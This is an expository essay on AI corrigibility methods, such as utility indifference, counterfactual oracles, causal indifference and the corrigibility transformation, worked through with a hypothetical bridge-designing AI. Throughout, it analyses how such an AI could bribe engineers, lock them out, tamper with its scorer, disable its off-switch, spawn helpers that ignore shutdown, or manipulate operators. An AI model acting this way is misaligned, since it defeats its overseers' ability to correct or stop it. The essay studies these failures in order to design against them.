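In 2010, Armstrong wrote that indifference to a particular outcome could be useful in many situations besides his example with explosives. He later mentioned it as an option for the AI in his sealed room, but didn't say how to set it up. Applying his correction to the AI that designs bridges takes only a few steps, though the application and its numbers are not his.

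### Correcting the value of success

Let X be successful outside interference. For example, an engineer accepts the AI's bribe and writes a perfect bridge into the simulation's memory. Before the correction, success is worth 1.00, a failed attempt 0.58 and ordinary designing 0.60. Success and failure share the same history up to the engineer's decision, including the time the AI has already spent on the attempt. The compensation term is therefore 0.58 − 1.00 = −0.42, and success becomes worth 0.58. If the attempt has a 0.3 probability of success, it is now worth:

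0.3 × 0.58 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.58

This is less than 0.60, so the AI keeps designing bridges. The correction makes the attempt's chance of success irrelevant, which no threatened penalty can do. An attempt that was 99% likely to succeed would be worth almost 1.00 to the uncorrected AI but still only 0.58 to the corrected one.

The value of success should be compared with that of a failed attempt, not with that of making no attempt. If the designers set the value of success to 0.60, an attempt would be worth 0.586, and the AI still wouldn't start one. But if it had started one for some other reason, it would prefer success to failure and work to succeed.

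Designers can define outside interference with a simulation precisely, as any difference between the recorded state and the abstract one. Defining "the AI turns against us" for a robot in the real world would be much harder.

If trying to interfere did not itself lower the AI's utility, a failed attempt would leave the AI with 0.60, and the correction would set the value of success to 0.60 too. The AI would then be indifferent between designing honestly and trying to interfere, so its choice would depend on how its program breaks ties. The AI in the explosives example also prefers to leave the operator alone by only a small margin.

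A small side benefit could therefore be enough to make the AI try. Suppose that talking to the engineers about a bribe also teaches the AI something about bridges, so that it ends up with a utility of 0.61 if they refuse. The correction then makes a successful bribe worth 0.61 too, so trying is worth 0.61, compared with 0.60 for designing alone. The AI therefore tries, and three times in ten an engineer edits the simulation. The correction removes the AI's reason to want interference, but the AI can still have other reasons to do things that cause it.

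An indifferent AI also has no reason to protect the run. If it noticed that a saboteur was about to alter the simulation, it would make no effort to warn the engineers.

The AI's incentive to get a second computer needs a separate correction. Extra hardware isn't outside interference, so the attempt is still worth 0.616. Designers can choose a second event, "the AI gets the computer", and lower the value of success from 0.70 to 0.58. The attempt is then worth 0.58, so the AI doesn't make it. Indifference can therefore remove an incentive that remains when an AI values only mathematical facts. However, the designers have to think of everything the AI might find useful, such as faster chips, money or the help of a programmer.

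As Armstrong defined it, the correction also needs both success and failure to remain possible, so it breaks down if an attempt is certain to succeed. Designers could keep failure possible by sending every change to the simulation's memory through a device that makes a quantum measurement and, very rarely, blocks the change. This would cover changes that engineers make in the normal way, but not those made by someone who opens the machine and bypasses the device.

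The correction also covers only one event. Suppose an engineer's first edit produces a bridge that scores 0.80. The compensation is now a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect the AI's later choices. Before compensation, leaving the bridge alone is worth 0.80, while trying for a second edit that could make it perfect is worth 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.846. The AI therefore tries for the second edit unless the designers have corrected for that too.

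### A fixed payoff for interference

An apparently simpler method is to give the AI a constant reward, c, whenever interference happens. This produces effective disbelief if the AI can't influence the interference. For example, suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a random hardware fault will disturb the run. The AI can design quickly, which scores 0.60 in an undisturbed run and 0.20 after a fault, or it can keep checking its work, which scores 0.59 in both cases. Without the constant reward, designing quickly is worth 0.56 and checking is worth 0.59. With it, they are worth 0.54 + 0.1c and 0.531 + 0.1c, so the AI designs quickly whatever c is. It plans as if the machine could not fail and has no reason to think about the hardware. But if a fault does occur, the engineers get a result that scores 0.20 instead of 0.59.

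If the AI can cause the interference, the size of c becomes important. An attempt at the bribe is worth:

0.3c + 0.7 × 0.58

With c = 0.5, this is 0.556, so the AI doesn't try. With c = 0.9, it is 0.676, so the AI tries. The AI tries only if the constant is above a threshold, which is about 0.65 when an attempt has a 0.3 probability of success and falls towards 0.60 as attempts become more reliable. A constant of 0.62 would therefore deter a weak AI but not a strong one, whose attempts are more likely to succeed.

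A constant low enough to discourage bribery gives the AI a reason to prevent interference, which may include the engineers' legitimate work. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that they will correct the simulated physics, which would reduce the AI's score from 0.60 to 0.40. The AI can lock them out, but doing so lowers its score by 0.01. If c is 0.5, locking them out is worth 0.59, which is more than the 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 it would get by leaving them alone. With the compensation term, a correction is worth 0.60, the same as no correction, so the AI would only lose 0.01 by locking the engineers out.

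The shutdown reward of 2 in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* is a very high constant, so it is safe only while the AI believes it can't cause the disturbance.

Effective disbelief can also go wrong when an agent sees the thing it is supposed to ignore. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) imagined two AIs, Alice and Bob, that each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each wants to have little effect on the world, but cares only about what happens if the other is switched off. Alice expects the laser to miss without Bob's coordinate, so she can give the correct coordinate and still expect to change very little. Bob does the same, and together they deflect the asteroid.

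The scheme works because neither AI observes the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to act as if the other were switched off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein expected them to come up with complicated explanations and behave unpredictably. The bridge AI could have the same problem if it cared only about undisturbed runs and then saw a perfect bridge appear from nowhere. It would have to act as if the simulation's own rules had somehow produced the bridge, and it might start designing on that basis.

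### Scoring the run that should have happened

A policy counterfactual takes a different approach, by making the score depend on what people would have done if the AI had followed a default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke define the counterfactual event, Y, by its probability after a history h:

P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀)

Here π₀ is the default policy, and the sum covers every possible starting state, s. The AI uses its evidence to infer how the world started, then calculates how likely X would have been from there under the default policy. Its actions can give it new evidence about the starting state but can't change that state, so Y is unriggable.

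For the bridge AI, the default policy could be to submit an ordinary design and communicate nothing else. Suppose the AI starts with a 0.2 probability that the engineers already intend to correct the physics. If it then sees the correction marked on a calendar, it may raise this to 0.9 and design for the corrected physics. Talking the engineers out of the correction wouldn't help, because they would have made it under the default policy.

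The designers should use the default policy only to determine how people would have changed the simulation, just as the concert robot's default policy determines only who would have had a wristband. They then score the AI's actual design in a run with those changes and no others. If they instead scored the whole simulated world as it would have gone under the default policy, the AI would get the same score whatever it did, and would have no reason to design a good bridge.

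Nobody would have written a perfect bridge into the memory under the default policy, so the edit doesn't count. The AI finishes with 0.58 whether its attempt succeeds or fails. The methods compare as follows in the two cases, where an AI that is considering a bribe would otherwise score 0.60, and an AI that is considering a lockout faces a 0.2 probability of a correction:

| Method | Bribe an engineer, or just design | Lock the engineers out, or leave them alone |
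|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.706 or 0.60: bribes | 0.59 or 0.56: locks them out |
| Compensation term | 0.58 or 0.60: designs | 0.59 or 0.60: leaves them alone |
| Constant of 0.5 | 0.556 or 0.60: designs | 0.59 or 0.58: locks them out |
| Constant of 0.9 | 0.676 or 0.60: bribes | 0.59 or 0.66: leaves them alone |
| Policy counterfactual | 0.58 or 0.60: designs | 0.55 or 0.56: leaves them alone |

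Only the compensation term and the policy counterfactual give the intended behaviour in both cases, but they differ in how the AI responds to a correction. With the compensation term, the AI ignores the possibility of a correction beforehand and designs for the new physics once the engineers have loaded it. With the policy counterfactual, it takes account only of corrections the engineers would have made under the default policy. Suppose the engineers discover an error only because the AI has built a bizarre bridge that exploits it. They would not have found the error under the default policy, so the AI would keep designing for the old physics even after they corrected it. This is a serious drawback for a research tool, since Armstrong wanted such AIs to find flaws in models, among other things.

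### Who computes the score?

Somebody or something has to work out what would have happened in the undisturbed run. The obvious method is to save the simulation's starting state and run the AI's design again on a clean machine. But the second run is also a physical computation in the real world. If the AI's utility is the number the clean machine produces, the AI has a reason to interfere with that machine. With a 0.1 probability of success, an attempt is worth 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.622, so the AI makes it. The AI has an incentive to try whenever its probability of success is above 4.8%, the same threshold as for the original machine. A third machine to check the second would have the same problem, though it might reduce the AI's chance of success.

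Armstrong and Levinstein faced a similar difficulty with their low-impact AI, which uses its own probability estimates to calculate a penalty for changing the world too much. They wanted designers to define the estimates abstractly, not as the output of "that box over there", because someone can always modify a box. If the bridge AI's score is an abstract fact about the undisturbed run, a clean machine only provides evidence about that score, and the AI would gain nothing by corrupting the evidence.

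But Armstrong and Levinstein also pointed out that it may be unclear how an agent really defines such a quantity. For example, a program might define the estimates properly but leave out the code that prepares their inputs. An AI could then change the result by changing that code. One argument is that a low-impact AI would make sure its future versions also had a low impact, but they didn't find this fully reassuring.

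The compensation term can be tampered with in the same way, because it is the difference between two expected values that some part of the system has to estimate. Suppose the designers define it as whatever the estimating program reports. If the AI can make the program report 0.50 for a successful bribe instead of 1.00, the compensation changes from −0.42 to +0.08. A successful bribe is then worth 1.08, more than a perfect bridge was worth before the correction.

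An abstract definition avoids this, but it brings back the problem of training an AI to value an abstract fact. Indifference makes the engineer's edit worthless to an AI that has the corrected utility function, but it doesn't help designers install that function.

### Answers that nobody reads

Researchers have developed a closely related idea in more detail for oracles, AIs that only answer questions. An oracle that is rewarded for being right has an incentive to influence people through its answers. For example, it could predict that a company's shares will soon be worthless, and the prediction might bankrupt the company by making investors and customers lose confidence. In 2010, Armstrong suggested making an oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers by sending them through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone reads them.

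Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this into a design called the counterfactual oracle. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and being released would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give an answer that gets it released.

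Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but it would also leave the oracle with no reason to give a useful answer. So after the oracle answers, a random event decides between two procedures:

- Usually, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. People then read the answer.
- Occasionally, the system erases the answer before anyone can read it. An automatic program keeps a hidden copy, waits to see what happens in the real world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

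The oracle's reward is R′ = I<sub>E</sub> · R, where R measures the accuracy of its answer, and I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. Since the reward is always 0 when people read the answer, the oracle answers as if nobody will ever read it, which is called effective disbelief.

For numerical questions, R can be a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to an oracle that reports the expected value of the quantity. One such rule is −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the answer. Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The oracle does best by answering 6, which has an expected score of −4, compared with −5 for answering 5 and −8 for answering 4. More precisely, the oracle reports the expected value of F given that an erasure happens. Nobody sees the answer in that case, so it can't change that value.

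As with other constant rewards, the oracle must be unable to influence the random event. With this scoring rule, an erased answer has an expected score of −4 and an answer that people read gets 0, so the oracle would prevent the erasure if it could. If the designers added 10 to every accuracy score, it would try to cause the erasure instead.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the training method on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If people did see it, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error on these fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not, because it kept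 predicting the profits companies would have made if nobody had seen the prediction.

An oracle that learned from public predictions would have had reason to predict 10.5 for the same company, since publishing that prediction would make it exactly true: 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment shows that learning from erased answers avoids this kind of self-fulfilling prediction in a simple case. It doesn't test whether the method would restrain a capable planner, because the network could only output a number and had no way to tamper with its score.

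People may want an answer that becomes false once they know it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks. A counterfactual oracle suits this task because it describes what would happen if nobody heard the warning, and people can then prevent those risks.

### What the automatic program has to do

The quality of the oracle's answers depends on how well they are scored when nobody reads them. "Will this medical treatment work?" is a useful question only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the automatic program receives the result. The program must also be secure. A critic in the online discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that the design moves the difficulty to this program without removing it. The best strategy for a superintelligent oracle might be to alter the program so that it always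 agrees with the answer. People couldn't check for this by reading the answer, because the method requires that nobody read it.

One reply was that the program can be very simple. It can obtain the true value before it handles the oracle's answer, then calculate the distance between the two numbers. Such a program gives an attacker much less to exploit than a person reading a persuasive paragraph does. But the true value has to come from a source such as a stock exchange's data feed, and the oracle mustn't be able to change it by any other route.

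The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody reads it and releases the oracle. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so the oracle has no interest in what happens afterward. He thought designers could build this limit into the reward and, if they had to train the oracle, into its training.

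In machine learning terms, an erasure means that the system has selected the current question for training, as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains. The system makes this selection after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't behave well only on the questions used for training. Ordinary training on old data lacks this safeguard, and the data may become less relevant over time. Some participants in the earlier discussion thought that a reward of 0 for every public answer could confuse the learning process, and suggested that the oracle should learn nothing from those answers instead.

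Even successful training may not produce an oracle that ignores the real world. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes compare such an oracle to a person who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person might choose an answer about the fictional world to impress their real friends. Likewise, an oracle could describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, but choose the description for its effect on us. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it disregards the consequences of its predictions.

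### Asking again

People whose answer is erased will want to ask the question again, but this undermines the method. The first oracle can foresee that they will consult a second one, so its best answer describes a world that the second oracle has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore ruled out repeating a question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow this rule, since they could easily end up asking the same thing in different words.

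A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that each oracle should assume all future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very strange world, in which the user has kept asking, lost every answer and become extremely frustrated. He preferred to limit repeated questions.

Two organisations with separate oracles can have the same problem without anyone repeating a question. Rubi and Johannes give the example of two AI companies asking about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own answer, but it accounts for people reading the other's.

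Suppose, using the numbers from the profit experiment, that one public prediction is enough to affect a company that would otherwise make a profit of 6. If the second oracle is going to predict 6, the first should predict 7.8. But if the first is going to predict 7.8, the second should predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. If they keep adjusting to each other, both approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was supposed to avoid. The organisations could solve this by using the same random event to erase both answers, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate. Both oracles would then predict 6.

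Other versions don't erase anything in the real world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that chooses its answers using a model of the world, called the planning world, and the erasure happens only in that model. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* proposed scoring each prediction against the world as it would have been if the oracle had given an empty answer. Rubi and Johannes consider replacing the oracle's answer with one from a simpler oracle that always gives fixed probabilities. The last two versions resemble a policy counterfactual, with the empty or fixed answer as the default policy.

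These versions don't have to lose any answers, and people have less reason to ask again. But with physical erasure, answers sometimes do go unread, and the oracle can learn from the result. If the erasure happens only in a model, the answers depend on how accurately the model describes a situation that may never occur.

### Erasure for the bridge AI

The engineers could also use physical erasure with the bridge AI, although Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the method for predictions. The AI would work in isolation until it submitted a finished design. In 99 cases out of 100, it would then get a fixed reward of 0 and shut down, and the engineers would read the design. In the remaining case, nobody would see the design, and an automatic program would test it in a fresh copy of the simulation and give the AI its score.

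Under this arrangement, the AI would gain nothing from Hibbard's bribe. If the engineers read the offer, the AI's reward is already settled, and if an erasure happens, there is nobody to accept it. Spending time on the bribe would lower the AI's expected utility from 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0060 to 0.01 × 0.58 = 0.0058. The AI also gains nothing by persuading people to change the simulation later. The drawback is that the engineers lose one design in a hundred and can't watch the AI while it works.

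The AI could still try to tamper with the automatic program. It would be worth trying if the chance of success during an erasure were above 4.8%, the same threshold as before. Scoring a bridge design is also much harder than scoring an oracle's profit prediction, which the program can do by subtracting the prediction from the actual profit. A bridge design has no true value to compare it with, so the program has to load a design file of perhaps eight million bits, all chosen by the AI, and simulate the result. A single flaw in the software that reads the file could let the AI write its own score.

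## Where does indifference fail?

An agent with a compensation term plans as if the chosen event were not going to happen, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the event. But it also has no reason to care about anything that would matter only if the event happened, such as the wiring of an off-switch. If the designers calculate the compensation too crudely, the agent can gain utility by choosing when the event happens.

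### Interference only in bad weather

Suppose the weather in the bridge simulation is random, with good and bad weather equally likely. The AI's bridge scores 1.0 in good weather and 0.2 in bad weather, so its expected score is 0.6. The chosen event is outside interference, and the designers use the kind of compensation that *Corrigibility* describes, with a separate term for each first action. The AI then values each first action by its average score across the runs in which nobody interferes.

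Before the weather is known, the AI persuades an engineer to edit the simulation if the weather turns out bad and to leave it alone otherwise. Every undisturbed run now has good weather, so undisturbed runs score 1.0 on average. The compensation makes the disturbed runs worth the same:

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0

The AI has raised its expected utility from 0.6 to 1.0 by influencing a person in the real world, although neither the weather nor the bridges have improved. The correction was meant to make such influence pointless. The AI would still gain if the engineer kept his promise in only half of the bad-weather runs, because the undisturbed runs would then average 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73.

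Soares and colleagues found that their own shutdown formula makes an agent behave as if it could make very unlikely things happen, a flaw nicknamed the "infinite improbability drive". For example, the agent could buy a lottery ticket and build a machine that presses its shutdown button unless the ticket wins. It would value this plan as if the ticket were certain to win.

Armstrong's original correction blocks the trick by giving each history its own compensation term. A run with bad weather is then worth 0.2 whether or not anyone interferes, so the engineer's promise leaves the AI's expected utility at 0.6. But people probably can't separate all the histories, and correcting several together is reliable only if interference is equally likely after each. The engineer's promise makes interference much more likely after bad weather, so this shortcut fails to block the trick.

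A completely reliable engineer causes a different problem. The engineer always interferes in bad weather, so there are no undisturbed bad-weather runs to compare with. The quantum device described earlier would leave a few, even if it blocked only one edit in a million. But the AI must have no influence over the device. If the AI could make the device block an edit only after some lucky event, it could use the device as it used the engineer.

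### Bets the AI is almost sure to lose

The AI has strange priorities even if nobody can influence the device. Once an engineer has decided to make an edit, the AI plans as if the device will block it, although the chance of this is one in a million.

Suppose the AI expects a score of 0.60, and somebody offers it a bet. If the device blocks the edit, the AI gets extra computing time that raises its score by 0.01. If the edit goes through, it loses computing time and its score falls by 0.30. The AI should refuse, because the edit will almost certainly go through. But if it takes the bet, the compensation gives the worlds where the edit goes through the same average value as the worlds where the device blocks it, which is 0.61. The AI therefore accepts and almost certainly ends up with 0.30. Anyone who understood the designers' correction could take most of the AI's resources this way.

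The AI's beliefs are accurate throughout. It knows that it will probably lose, but the compensation covers the loss.

### No reason to look after the off-switch

The compensation also makes up for what the AI loses by breaking its off-switch. Suppose the bridge AI could take over the cable that connects it to the switch and use it to move data faster, raising its score from 0.60 to 0.61. As in the earlier shutdown example, it gets 1 for shutting down after a press and 0 for carrying on. If it takes the cable, it can't shut down after a press, so it gets 0 instead of 1. But its compensation rises from −0.40 to 0.61, so its total is 0.61 instead of 0.60, and it takes the cable.

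The same reasoning applies to anything the AI builds. Suppose it writes a helper program to test designs, and making the helper obey the switch would reduce the AI's score by 0.01. The AI then writes the helper without that feature, so when the engineers press the switch, the AI stops but the helper keeps running.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, examined these failures using a model that separates the AI's decision to obey from whether the AI and everything it has created actually stop. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

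- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that the human asks whenever shutting down would be better than letting it continue.
- **Caution:** the human can always shut it down without suffering a loss.

The caution condition is included because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent meeting all three conditions doesn't leave the human worse off on average.

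The proof for utility indifference establishes only a weaker result, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually arise but might have disobeyed others. Even this result depends on several assumptions. One is that the agent will still be able to obey after its first action, whatever that action is. This excludes the missing cable and the disobedient helper by assumption, so the proof doesn't show that indifference prevents them. The proof also assumes that an agent planning for a world without shutdown requests will leave the human vigilant.

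Some methods of this kind do give the agent a reason to protect its safety features. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that makes an agent accept changes to its goals. In the paper's model, the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of this layer. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", which excludes universes with forces strong enough to break the safety features. The paper leaves open what an agent damaged by a successful attack should do.

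Another response is to require less of the agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside the repair and preservation of safety measures and requires only that, in specified circumstances, an agent shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests. It also drops the rule that an agent should never cause such a request, since people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. An indifferent bridge AI would have no reason to ask anyone to stop it, even if it discovered that its work was about to cause a disaster in the real world.

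### When the AI redesigns itself

Armstrong expected that an indifferent AI would stay indifferent if it redesigned itself, though he warned that this wasn't guaranteed. The bridge example shows why it normally would. If the AI removed its correction, its future self would spend time trying to bribe engineers and would score 0.58 whenever it failed. The present AI also values a successful bribe at 0.58, so it prefers to keep the correction and score 0.60.

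However, this preference is worth only 0.02. Suppose the AI finds a redesign that adds 0.03 to its score by making it faster, but also removes the correction. The present AI would value the result at 0.61, even though its future self would waste time on bribes, so it would adopt the redesign. Nothing would then stop it from wanting the engineers to edit the simulation.

An agent that actively wanted people to be able to correct it would have a stronger reason to reject the redesign. *The Veto Variable* summarises alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that corrigibility may be a "broad basin", meaning that an agent close enough to being corrigible would tend to fix its own remaining faults, and notes that no result yet settles whether he is right. Even if he is, his argument wouldn't apply to indifference, which is the absence of a preference about being corrected. An indifferent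 agent that noticed a fault in its own indifference would have little reason to report it.

### The event that designers forgot

Indifference covers only the event that the designers chose. If they choose "an engineer writes to the simulation's memory", the AI can instead persuade an engineer to load a world with weaker gravity, where better bridges are possible. If the attempt has a 0.3 probability of success and success would give a perfect score, the expected score from trying is still 0.706.

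A broader definition doesn't necessarily help. It could cover any difference between the recorded state and what the simulation's rules imply, but when an engineer loads new rules, the simulation follows them perfectly, so there is no difference to detect. If the definition instead covered any human influence on the simulation, it would include the engineers' ordinary corrections. The AI would then plan as if nobody would ever correct the physics, which may not be what the designers want from a research tool.

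Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a similar problem with off-switches. Designers can penalise an AI for pressing a button that disables its off-switch, but they can't penalise every way to prevent a shutdown if there are too many to list, or if the AI notices one they have missed.

### Causal indifference

Causal indifference is a variant that values outcomes as if the event had been set from outside, rather than as if the agent had learned of it. This removes the AI's reason to arrange interference in bad weather. If the AI learned that nobody had interfered, it could infer that the weather was good. But if something from outside prevented the engineer from interfering, good and bad weather would still be equally likely. The AI therefore expects 0.6 with or without the engineer's promise.

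In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of:

E[R<sub>N</sub> | do(no request)] + E[R<sub>S</sub> | do(request)]

R<sub>N</sub> is the reward for normal work, and R<sub>S</sub> penalises the agent if it or anything it has created fails to stop. The word "do" means that something outside the agent determines whether there is a request.

The agent considers both cases, so it has a reason to prepare for both. If the penalty is large, it loses far more by failing to stop than it gains from the cable, so it leaves the cable alone. It also makes its helper program obey the switch.

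Causal indifference can also prepare an AI for a change of goal. Suppose the engineers may correct the simulated physics. If the AI specialises in the old physics, it gets a utility of 0.60 without the correction and 0.20 with it. If it works more flexibly, it gets 0.55 without the correction and 0.50 with it. An AI with a compensation term plans as if there will be no correction, so it specialises. If the designers give the two cases equal weight, a causally indifferent AI values specialising at 0.40 and working flexibly at 0.525, so it works flexibly.

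Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) used the method described earlier to build such an agent. Very rare random events either jam its button or press it automatically, and the agent cares only about those cases. Taylor noted that it would gather resources beforehand and put off important decisions until it knew which goal it would have. This could strengthen the bridge AI's incentive to get more computers.

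One of two worse problems Taylor identified is that the agent accepts bad bets. In the cases it cares about, whether the button goes down has nothing to do with what people want. The agent will bet as if this were always true, so someone with ordinary beliefs could exploit it.

The other problem is how people might react to a jammed button. They might try to press it, find that it won't move, and bomb the machine instead. Suppose that if the bridge AI's button is jammed, there is a 0.3 probability that the engineers try it and then destroy the machine, leaving it with a score of zero. Its expected score in the jammed case is then 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. If it manipulates the engineers so that they won't destroy the machine, which lowers its score by 0.02, it can expect 0.58, so it manipulates them. It has to do this before it knows whether the button is jammed, so it also manipulates engineers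 whose button works.

Operators could promise never to use force if the button fails, but Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic. Taylor thought both problems arose because the agent ignores nearly everything likely to happen, and was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid them.

### Obeying a request after influencing it

Carey and Everitt proved that causal indifference can produce a fully shutdown-instructable agent. The proof assumes that at least one course of action would let the agent obey, so it covers agents that could build disobedient helpers but have better options. But it also assumes that the agent's best plan would leave the human vigilant.

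They gave a counterexample in which this assumption is false. An operator is equally likely to want the AI to shut down or to continue. Without manipulation, the operator asks for what they want. The AI gets more reward if it manipulates the operator, but the operator may then fail to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever request it receives. On average, this leaves the operator worse off than if the AI had shut down.

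The AI manipulates the operator for the extra reward, not to avoid being shut down, and would do so even if no shutdown were possible. Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible, suggests how this could happen. If flattery makes conversations longer and also makes users less likely to notice that they would be better off leaving, an indifferent chatbot would flatter them to prolong the conversation. Fewer users would then ask it to close, although it would still do so as soon as it was asked.

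Designers could instead make obedience, vigilance and caution strict requirements, and let the AI maximise its reward only within them. Carey and Everitt showed that this works whenever some policy meets all three. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human, so an AI could apply them exactly only if it already knew the human's utility function. If designers had that function, they could have the AI maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt hoped that partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, would be enough in practice.

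### Cutting one causal path

Causal indifference is a special case of path-specific objectives, a method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022. Designers draw a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects, choose a path through it, and score the agent as if its actions had no effect along that path. For causal indifference, the path runs from the agent's first action to the human's request.

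Designers could cut the path that runs from the bridge AI's design file, through the engineers, to the simulation's memory. The file would still determine which bridge the simulation builds, so the AI would still have a reason to design a good one. But if it hid Hibbard's bribe in the file, its score would be the same as if the engineers had never read the offer. A policy counterfactual works similarly, because it also scores the AI using the changes that engineers would have made without its influence.

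The method depends on the diagram being complete. If the designers leave out a path, such as one through the company that supplies the computers, the AI can still gain by using it. Cutting a path also doesn't stop effects from travelling along it. If the most efficient bridge design happens to mislead the engineers, the AI has no reason to choose another design or warn them.

### A free way to refuse

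Researchers have continued to propose alternatives. *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists several families of them, including goals with a time limit and Thornley's approach, in which an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a two-step solution to the problem that designers can't list every way of blocking an update to an agent's goal.

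The first is to let the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways, including ways that the designers never thought of. The second step removes the benefit of refusing. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all updates, and it gets this predicted value as its reward whether it refuses or not. It also gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

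R<sub>C</sub> = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Here Q is the predicted value. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it doesn't try to preserve its goal for later.

Consider again the engineers who have a 0.2 probability of correcting the simulated physics, which would reduce the AI's score from 0.60 to 0.40. The AI can lock them out at a cost of 0.01. If the designers treat the correction as an update and set δ to 0.001, its options have these values:

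| What the AI does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the engineers alone and refuses updates | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Leaves the engineers alone and accepts updates | 0.56 | 0.601 |
| Locks the engineers out and refuses updates | 0.59 | 0.590 |
| Locks the engineers out and accepts updates | 0.59 | 0.591 |

The AI therefore leaves the engineers alone and accepts their correction. Hudson proved that an AI with a transformed goal of this kind performs the same as one with the original goal until somebody requests an update. The proof assumes that an action's results depend only on the action, not on the goal behind it. The weather trick also fails, because the prediction depends on the AI's own refusal, not on whether the engineers happen to interfere. If the AI refuses every update, the weather is still good only half the time.

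The timing of the reward also reduces the incentive for self-modification. The agent gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that changes its goal or predictions would come too late to increase that reward.

The method shares a weakness with utility indifference, because both rely on small losses of utility to discourage unwanted behaviour. If the AI could lock the engineers out without losing any utility, it would be indifferent between doing so and leaving them alone. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update system always reduces the agent's utility.

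The agent also accepts updates only through channels its designers have designated, because people wouldn't want just anyone to be able to change an AI's goal. If the proper switch fails and somebody cuts the power instead, the agent may still resist them, much like the agent that manipulates people who might resort to bombs.

Hudson extended the method to cover successors. An agent can also refuse updates to any agents it creates, and it gets a large penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible. This requires a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, the list could include training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. An AI that could write any kind of program might find an action that wasn't on the list.

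The transformation wouldn't solve the original problem with simulated-world designs. The transformed AI acts as the original would if it could refuse updates, which includes bribing an engineer. The bribe would be worth 0.707, compared with 0.601 for ordinary designing. The AI would let the engineers correct or stop it if they discovered the bribe in time, but it would still have a reason to offer the bribe.

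### Ranking obedience above the task

The missing incentives can also be added directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposed giving an agent five separate utility functions, in this order of priority:

1. Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch as likely to work as before.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that are hard to reverse.
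5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights that make the higher priorities dominate. For example, say waiting for approval scores 1, acting without it scores −1, and the task scores between −1 and 1. If approval has a weight of 10 and the task has a weight of 1, the agent loses 20 by acting without approval and can gain at most 2 from the task.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no penalty on an ordinary utility scale can rule out disobeying an order to shut down, since a large enough task reward could always outweigh the penalty. Nayebi can use finite weights because he limits the task reward.

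Unlike an indifferent AI, Nayebi's agent would lose utility by removing the cable from its off-switch. But the second of its five utility functions penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, including an increase, so as written it would discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch. Nayebi would hard-wire the five functions and make every successor inherit them exactly.

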